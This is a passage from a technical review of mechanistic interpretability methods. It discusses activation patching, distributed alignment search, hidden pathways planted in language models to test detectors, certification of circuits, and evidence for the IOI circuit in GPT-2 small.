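The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the model returns the source prompt's answer. The direction would probably not work for other facts, and many directions might pass the same test. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

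Overfitting can't explain the IOI result, though, because the test prompts used new names, objects and places, and a new sentence template. The single-pair design also matters less for the comparison with ROME, because ROME rewrites one fact at a time.

### Which parts of a network count as units?

These objections reflect a disagreement about what to call the network's own mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard the directions as facts about distributed representations, which are spread over many neurons, and would treat a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure in the network. One can describe the toy network's computation as $x - x + x$, where the supposedly illusory direction supplies the first $x$. When $x$ is 1, replacing that first term with 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, which is also the patch's result.

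Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. They give a rotated set of axes in which the roles are reversed:

| Role | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the signal | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
| Disconnected | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −2)/√6 |
| Dormant | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1)/√3 |

In the rotated axes, the "illusory" direction carries the signal, and the old "true" direction is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Both descriptions fit the network equally well.

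In the toy network, which patch takes the activations off-distribution also depends on the choice of axes, so that test cannot settle the matter. The patched state (3, 2, 1) sets the second unit to 2, a value it never has on natural inputs, but the state's value along each of the rotated axes does occur naturally. The state (1, 0, 5), which comes from copying the "true" unit, has a value of 4/√3 along the rotated dormant axis, where natural inputs always give 0.

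Makelov and colleagues reply that real models don't allow this much freedom in defining units. The trained MLP direction would be the normal carrier of name order only if units combined the MLP layer's neurons with signals that bypass the layer through the residual stream. They consider such units unprincipled, because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. Heads matter most in tasks that rearrange information from the prompt, such as IOI, while research has linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. If the layer is a unit, it normally writes almost nothing about name order, and the patch pushes its output off-distribution.

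Even if we keep to component boundaries, we can describe the directions inside the layer in more than one way. We could replace the disconnected and dormant directions with their sum and difference. Both would then seem to carry name order, with opposite effects that cancel, and the patch would break the cancellation by changing only one. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but find it unlikely. It would require almost exact cancellation, probably in every MLP layer between two communicating parts, and the random layer produced the same effect without having learned any such cancellation.

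Under either description, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, the rest of the network receives only the net effect.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether components such as MLP layers are meaningful boundaries for an explanation. If they are, the patch creates a route that the full model doesn't use. But the same direction can be part of the model's structure if an explanation may use units that cross those boundaries, or count contributions that always cancel. The two sides disagree less about the layer itself, since Wu and colleagues also conclude that it carries hardly any information about name order. An explanation of how GPT-2 small normally chooses the name can omit the direction, but predicting what an edit to that layer could do requires it.

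## How common are wrong-route successes, and can they be detected?

A wrong-route success is an intervention that produces the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't use on natural inputs. The kind researchers can detect seems rare in ordinary patching experiments. Available tests miss most cases of a subtler kind, so its frequency is unknown. Makelov and colleagues expected the illusion they described to be widespread, while Wu and colleagues called the evidence from real models weak.

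### Interventions often leave the natural range

One possible warning sign is an internal activation that never occurs when the model runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily patching produces one. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disk of radius $r$, centered on zero. One input's activation is $(r, 0)$ and another's is $(0, r)$, both on the edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the center is

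$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

This point lies outside the disk, although each of its coordinates is natural by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every convex shape (one without dents or holes) except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes.

Mean ablation can also move activations outside their natural range. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out, the mean of points on a circle lies at its center, not on the circle.

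Grant and colleagues then tested three methods of altering activations in Llama-based language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features. The third is a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS). All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues note that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

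### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range harmless if it has no effect on later layers, as with a change along a disconnected direction. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output under the intervention.

They illustrate the pernicious case with a small network that has three hidden units:

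$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the three units sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The patch adds the average difference between A and B activations, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to a B activation:

| Run | Activation | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
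| A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The patch changes both answers to "A". On the first B input, it does so through the third unit, which no natural input activates. On the second B input, the hidden units take exactly the values they have for the first A input, so the rest of the computation is natural. Both patched activations are the same distance from the nearest natural one, about 0.87, so distance doesn't distinguish the two cases in this network.

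Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. If the network then no longer outputs "A", they attribute the original success to the patched activation's departure from the natural ones. In this example, though, both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A activations, where the network outputs "B". The check therefore rejects the natural route along with the hidden one. As with mean ablation, a point between natural activations may produce different behavior from any of them.

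A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in untested contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", which depends on a context signal. After the patch on the first B input, the network switches to "C" when this signal exceeds 0.75, whereas without the patch the signal must exceed 1.25. A researcher who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would miss this effect.

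Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Suppose a patch makes a model write "she" instead of "he" through a hidden pathway. This is good evidence that the patch can control the pronoun, but not that the model normally chooses pronouns this way. Even a departure that doesn't change a layer's output can mislead someone who wants to explain the layer's individual weights, because the weights' responses to it may be large but cancel out.

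Grant and colleagues tried to reduce departures from natural activations by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural ones with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They warn that the penalty reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of hidden pathways, and they leave open how to recognize a harmful departure.

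### Planting a pathway to know the true route

In an ordinary model, researchers can't check a detector's results because they don't know which successes took the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two main tasks were subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that".

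Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP layer at the final token:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is that input and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes $\tilde{x}$ past the threshold activates the unit. Once active, many of these units push the model toward one of the task's two answers. If rerunning a successful intervention with the planted units switched off makes the answer revert, the success depended on those units.

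Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway:

| Kind | Where the planted signal goes | What looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units | Single units |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | A single neuron |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Single neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range | Only the combination |

In total they ran about 1.4 million interventions, including copies of whole activations, average differences and several versions of DAS.

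### Distance is a poor detector

Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-route success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested two measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones: the distance to its nearest neighbor and the distance from the flat surface that best fits its neighborhood. On the pronoun task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and kind of pathway. On the agreement task, neither exceeded 0.62.

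A score below 0.5 means that wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations was often enough to trigger a planted pathway that favored the desired answer, while getting that answer by the model's own route took a larger change. This may depend on how they built the pathways, whose thresholds lie just beyond the natural range.

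More elaborate measures were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for activations naturally varying more in some directions than others, scored from 0.28 to 0.82. A test proposed by Grant and colleagues adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. It scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

Nearest-neighbor distance was more useful when Liu and Chen also counted failed interventions. It scored from 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying interventions in which the planted units supplied most of the margin between the answers. But it worked worst on successful interventions, which researchers usually use to build their explanations.

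The size of the change to an activation also doesn't reliably reveal a wrong route. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping an activation's component along one direction never moves it further than copying the whole vector does. A trained direction can therefore activate an unused pathway with a change of ordinary size.

Some current work still relies on such measures. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2, and labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. By this rule, nearly any flagged patch that works well counts as pernicious, regardless of the route it takes.

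*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes a more careful argument about patching in Gemma 3. The patched activations were very similar to the original ones in direction and length. Patching one token recovered 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence, while an equally unusual patch at the next token had almost no effect (−1.4%). This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that responds only to the first of these two tokens.

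### Clamping the later units

Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they record its range at the final token across natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run and clamp every neuron to its range, so a neuron that would go above its usual maximum stays at that maximum. If the answer loses much of its lead, it depended on unnatural activity. The score, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), is

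$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patched run has a logit difference of 5, clamping lowers it to 1, and a typical natural prompt has 4. The HPC is then (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so the patch relied on unnatural activity for as much of a lead as the model normally has. A departure that all later layers ignore gets a score of 0.

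For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, this detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. The scores are high partly because of how the test is set up. A silent unit's natural range is just zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that determines the true label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these three pathways as a sanity check.

The in-range pathways are harder to detect because no single neuron has an unusual activation. On the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Liu and Chen tried to detect unnatural combinations of activations by first moving each layer's activation onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the pronoun task, it reached only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

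Even for visible pathways, the exact scores are somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping detector's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76, so they report averages over many experiments. Clamping may also trigger self-repair, in which case the lost lead wouldn't accurately measure how much the original run depended on the unusual activity.

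### Training finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways and found that it often used those pathways. On the pronoun task, a silent, hijack or distributed pathway supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and kind of pathway. In-range pathways, which were apparently harder for training to exploit, did so in only 6% to 25% of successes.

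Results for agreement varied more. For the three visible kinds, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2, but 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal, which made training less likely to produce a shortcut.

These percentages show what training does when a convenient shortcut exists, not how often models contain one. The planted units were easy to trigger and had strong effects, since exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3. Directions trained before the pathways existed also triggered them often when Liu and Chen scaled up the swap. In the Pythia models, the visible pathways supplied most of the lead in 39% to 63% of the resulting successes on the pronoun task. A large swap can therefore trigger a hidden pathway even if the direction wasn't trained to find one.

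In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers largely solved the problem for ordinary DAS. It reduced the share of pronoun successes dominated by the visible pathways from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This penalty acts on the patch's downstream effects, whereas Grant and colleagues' penalty acts on the patched activation itself.

The penalty failed when DAS couldn't use the model's normal signal. Liu and Chen's restricted DAS excludes the 32 directions along which the activations vary most and the direction DAS had found in the original model. The penalty reduced how often restricted DAS succeeded on the pronoun task, but visible pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes.

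### How often does it happen in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four original models, adding the IOI task for three of them. They flagged a success if its HPC exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For whole-activation patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes on any task.

Restricted DAS is a more suspicious case because it has to work without the most obvious signal. Excluding only one of the leading directions, plus the one that ordinary DAS had found, gave these results:

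| Model and task | Successes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, all three tasks | 2,232 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | 206 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 154 | 49 |

The Pythia result suggests that succeeding without the main directions isn't itself a sign of a wrong route. The model may simply spread its normal signal over more directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

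In Qwen, 49 of restricted DAS's successes on the agreement task (32%) were suspicious. Restricted DAS succeeded in only 6% of attempts, so these cases are about 2% of all attempts. All 49 came from patches at the final token in layer 20, and the patches pushed neurons that are active on natural inputs beyond their usual range. Ordinary DAS at the same place produced only 2 suspicious cases in 808 successes. Liu and Chen call the 49 cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway that could be switched off to confirm the verdict.

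To find out what the test could miss, they ran a positive control that applied the same threshold to known wrong-route successes in the models with planted pathways. The test flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against frequent reliance on single neurons outside their natural range, at least for these tasks and places. They are almost no evidence about reliance on unusual combinations. If a fifth of all successes depended on such combinations and the test caught 2.6% of those successes, it would flag only about 0.5% of all successes, which is compatible with what Liu and Chen found.

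The test also leaves out much of the network. It clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models it covers only every second later layer. It could therefore miss a hidden pathway that works through attention. This gap is serious because attention carried most of the DAS effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz found at places the network barely uses.

### From patching to isolated circuits

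All of these measurements concern patching, usually of one activation vector at one token. Isolating a circuit replaces far more activations, including the outputs of the other 118 heads in the case of the 26-head IOI circuit. The low rates for single patches therefore don't imply that isolated circuits rarely take a wrong route.

Testing patches one at a time would also miss interactions between replacements, such as the one Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between the IOI circuit and the heads around it. Their formula doesn't extend directly to mean ablation, because it compares runs on two actual inputs and an average activation comes from neither.

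The warning about distance does apply here. Resampled signals are natural individually and cause problems only in combination, so checking the replaced parts one at a time would find nothing wrong, no matter how the kept parts responded.

The results for trained directions are also a reason to be cautious about circuits found by training a mask. Gao and colleagues expect unnatural activations to help performance only rarely, but the DAS results show that training can find those exceptions. A mask search might find them too, although it can only switch existing connections on or off, while DAS can choose any direction. Liu and Chen didn't run a circuit search on their planted models, so the 81% to 100% figures don't apply to masks.

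In principle, researchers could clamp the parts of an isolated circuit in the same way. This would expose the wrong route in the first toy network, the one with parts R and K. K is always 0 on natural inputs, so clamping would hold it at 0, and the isolated circuit could no longer distinguish the two inputs.

Clamping would be less likely to catch S2 Hacking, in which mean ablation hides the second "Mary" from the IOI circuit. The kept heads then behave much as they do on ordinary prompts with only one "Mary". If the natural ranges were measured on a set that included such prompts, each head could stay within its range while the circuit handled the harder prompt by the wrong route.

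## What would show that a circuit takes the model's own route?

No single test would show this, because for each available test, some wrong route can pass it. But the tests miss different wrong routes, so passing several is much better evidence than passing one. For example, comparing a head's attention in the full model and the isolated circuit exposed S2 Hacking. Another test checks whether the model fails on prompts where the proposed steps should fail, without replacing any signals. More demanding tests try a whole range of replacement signals, or remove the parts outside the circuit in every combination instead of all at once.

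### Proving a match for every replacement

Ordinary ablations try one replacement value or a sample of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit matches the model for every value in a continuous range. They call a circuit $C$ patching-robust if, for each reference input $x$,

$$\|f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(Z)$$

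Here $f_G$ is the full model, $f_C$ the isolated circuit, $\bar{C}$ everything outside the circuit, and $\delta$ the tolerated error. $Z$ is a continuous region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. $\mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(Z)$ contains the activations that $\bar{C}$ takes when the full model runs on an input from $Z$. The definition therefore amounts to resample ablation with infinitely many replacement inputs.

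To check it, they join two copies of the network. One runs on a replacement input $z$ and supplies the signals from outside the circuit, and the other runs the circuit on $x$. A verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole region of inputs, then tries to prove that the error never exceeds $\delta$. The search starts from the full network and deletes parts one by one as long as the proof still succeeds.

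They compared this with the same search under zero and mean ablation:

| Image task | Robust circuits, zero ablation | Robust circuits, mean ablation | Average time for a certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

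The certified circuits are all robust by construction, and they were about as large as the circuits that ordinary searches found. The ordinary searches took less than a second, but between 37% and 67% of their circuits failed for at least one replacement in the range.

A certificate rules out circuits that work only because of the particular replacement value chosen. In the first toy network, where R produces the output and K never fires, suppose we replace R's signals with those from an input $z$ between 0 and 1. K alone then outputs $z$ when $x$ is 0 and $2 - z$ when $x$ is 1. The error can reach 1, so K fails certification.

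The variant with two correcting units, K and L, passes certification because its output equals $x$ whenever both of R's signals come from the same input. The certificate proves that the circuit suffices, which is weaker than proving that the network uses it.

The other limitation is size. The experiments used small image classifiers, and the circuits had about 5 to 66 parts, which were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other tasks. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

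A different kind of certificate does work on GPT-2 small. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee that a circuit stays the same when someone edits a few of the prompts used to find it. They search for the circuit on many random subsets of the prompts and keep the parts that turn up consistently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run drops 90% of the prompts at random and a part appears in more than 90% of the circuits found. If someone edits four prompts, about 66% of runs ($0.9^4$) drop all four, so the edits don't affect those runs. At worst, the part disappears from the other 34%, which still leaves it in more than half of all runs.

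On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at the same or higher accuracy. But the certificate only guarantees stability, so a circuit that takes the wrong route would also be certified if the search found it reliably.

### Removing parts in every combination

The K and L circuit passed because both of R's signals changed together. Scaling them separately exposes it. The network's output is $x + r_2 - r_1$, so if $r_1 = m_1 x$ and $r_2 = m_2 x$, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ anywhere from 0 to 1, the output for $x = 1$ is $1 + m_2 - m_1$:

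| Signal removed | Output for $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $r_1$ only | 2 |
| $r_2$ only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing $r_2$ alone loses the answer, and removing $r_1$ alone switches on K. Removing both is harmless because K's output replaces the lost answer. If the network didn't use these signals, removing either one alone would also be harmless. The single removals therefore reveal a dependence that isolating the circuit hides, because isolation tests only the last row, where both signals are removed.

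The table also shows that adding a genuine part of the mechanism can break a working circuit. If we add $r_2$ to the circuit and still remove $r_1$, the output rises to 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit passes a stricter version of their test. In that version, the circuit must match the model over a whole region of inputs, and the replacements must cover at least that region and include every mixture of replaced signals from different inputs. If a circuit passes, any larger circuit that contains it passes too.

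*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* turns the any-combination requirement into a training method. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors. A second network estimates how important each piece $c$ is on a given input, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The test then multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A piece with $g_c = 1$ stays at full strength, while one with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength. An adversarial optimizer searches for the values of $r_c$ that make the output differ most from the full model's. Training adjusts the pieces and their importance estimates to keep this difference small, and also penalizes rating many pieces as important.

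The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The result had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. With random values of $r_c$, the model's prediction loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did far more damage:

| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
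| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces wreck the output, and random sampling would have been unlikely to reveal them. The paper acknowledges that the decomposition doesn't fully meet its own standard.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set a weaker requirement in its forerunner, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They kept only the most influential pieces for each input and removed all the others together. This recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, with small errors. In some cases they also trained the hidden activations to match the original network's, because the pieces might otherwise produce the same outputs by a different computation.

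A counterexample in the later paper shows why removing everything else at once isn't enough. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training input, each producing the model's output on that input and nothing else. With only the right piece switched on, every answer would be correct, but the pieces would be a lookup table from which we'd learn nothing about the model. Leaving some of the other pieces partly on would expose this by making the answers wrong.

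Any-combination ablation can still miss half of a redundant mechanism, such as one of two identical sub-circuits that can each produce the answer alone. The method also takes a lot of compute, with 400,000 training steps for this small model. Even if the adversary finds no damaging combination, one may still exist.

### Models with known mechanisms

All of these tests need to be checked on models whose route is already known. One source of such models is Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. Its models are unrealistic, since most of their weights are zero and no two features share the same neurons.

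In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic models to follow known algorithms. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. During training, they swapped a value in the model and the matching value in the algorithm, and penalized any difference between the two outputs. With this penalty alone, parts of the model with no assigned step could still influence the answer, so they also penalized the model whenever a swap in one of those parts changed the answer.

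Even these mechanisms are known only relative to the interventions used in training. Under mean ablation, only the circuit's parts affected the output, but under zero ablation some parts outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Known mechanisms are most useful for comparing methods. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks found little difference between ACDC and a search that learns a mask over nodes, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench (p ≈ 0.0004). Geng and colleagues also used known mechanisms to show that a faithfulness score can rank a nearly random circuit above the true one.

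A method's success on InterpBench's models is weaker evidence about circuits in ordinary models. InterpBench's training suppresses the influence of parts outside the circuit, so replacing those parts does little harm, whereas the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small interacts strongly with the heads around it. Models with deliberately planted pathways, like Liu and Chen's, would be a harder test. InterpBench's models are also very small and each implements only one algorithm, but they are quick to make, taking about one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

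### Replacements that disturb the model least

A true circuit can also fail a test because the replacement signals conflict with the real ones. Li and Janson designed optimal ablation in 2024 to reduce this risk. It fixes each replaced component at the constant that changes the model's predictions least.

Optimal ablation makes small circuits look much better. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the lowest loss Li and Janson reached was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation also narrows the gap between circuits found by hand and by search. Under the other ablations, searches found IOI circuits smaller than the published one with 84–85% less loss, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson argue that the smaller gap favors their method, because the published circuit came from a careful study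 of the model and should contain the important parts.

This is reasonable evidence that optimal ablation rejects fewer true circuits. But optimal ablation doesn't catch more false ones, because its constants can be tuned until a wrong route works, as they were for K in the first toy network.

Later use in the MIB benchmark leaves less room for this. Mueller and colleagues tune the constants for each component separately, in up to 1,000 steps, while the rest of the model runs normally, and then reuse those constants in the circuit search. If we tune R's two signals separately, $r_1$ settles at 1, which keeps K off, and $r_2$ settles at 0.5. K alone then outputs 0.5 for both inputs, so it no longer passes. But if we tune the two signals together as a single component, K passes again.

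### Are these demands too strict?

A correct explanation can fail a harsh test, because a real mechanism may work only in its normal context. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the example of a model with more circuits than neurons. Each idle circuit adds a little noise, which normally mostly cancels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The total is typically around 1. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 50, which could easily change the answer even though none of those circuits helped compute it.

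The adversary must use the same removals for every input in a batch, so it can't exploit the noise on one particular input. How much robustness to require remains an open question. The paper suggests requiring it for the removals that people would realistically make when they study or edit the model.

Whether the objection holds depends on the claim. If someone claims that a few parts are enough alone, a failure under a permitted replacement counts against the claim. If the claim is only that the model uses those parts in its normal context, the failure may mean that the test destroyed that context. Restoring some of the intact model's signals can help show whether it did. For either claim, the researcher has to state which outside conditions the mechanism needs. In the toy network, the claim "R supplies the answer through $r_2$, while $r_1$ keeps K off" passes tests that "$r_2$ supplies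 the answer" fails.

Real models may need many such conditions. Barez and colleagues note that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviors depend on redundant pathways. They also note that parts of the model outside a circuit may handle edge cases.

### A checklist for the IOI circuit

Papers on circuits seldom state the assumptions behind their evidence. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often presented scores such as faithfulness as causal evidence without explaining when such scores count as causal evidence. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, had similar results, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions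 would change if it failed.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare claims with the evidence usually offered for them. A typical claim is that a circuit is a key mediator of some behavior. The usual evidence is that ablating the circuit changes the behavior on the tested prompts, which supports a claim about that ablation but doesn't single out one circuit. They give the analogy of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetized, and the difference shows when someone brings a magnet near. Similarly, telling two routes apart requires an intervention that affects them differently.

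*CircuitKIT* accordingly reports several checks instead of a single score. For the published IOI circuit, the claims and evidence line up as follows:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| These parts can produce the behavior | The isolated circuit matches the model prompt by prompt, errors included, under several ablations | 99% agreement on held-out prompts under resampling, but only 15.2% on the model's errors under mean ablation |
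| The model uses these parts | Removing them from the intact model changes its answers, after allowing for backups and interactions | Resampling all 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but some single heads barely matter |
| The model uses them in this way | Signals inside the circuit match in both runs, and swaps and new prompts have the predicted effects | Repeating "Mary" causes errors as predicted, but one head's attention changes in isolation |

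The first claim holds for the right answers on standard prompts, but not for the model's full predictions. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced the object and place as well as the names, the median KL divergence was 5.12, almost the same as the mean, so a few odd prompts can't explain the mismatch. They also calculated that about 1,300 random pairs of prompts and replacements are enough to put an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the 95th percentile of the divergence. If an automated search had found the circuit, the first claim would also need the same search on an untrained network as a control.

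The second claim is well supported for the heads as a group, because removing them reduces the model's lead for the right name by more than the lead's usual size. The evidence is weaker for individual heads, whose measured effects depend on whether a researcher adds or removes their signal. The evidence also doesn't show that the model uses only these heads, because some excluded heads contribute to the model's errors.

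The third claim is only partly supported. The three proposed steps can't explain how GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" when both names repeat. The isolated circuit can't explain it either, because of S2 Hacking. A better test would keep the signals from both repeated names, vary each separately, and check whether the S-inhibition heads' attention and the final answer change in the same way in the full model and the isolated circuit.
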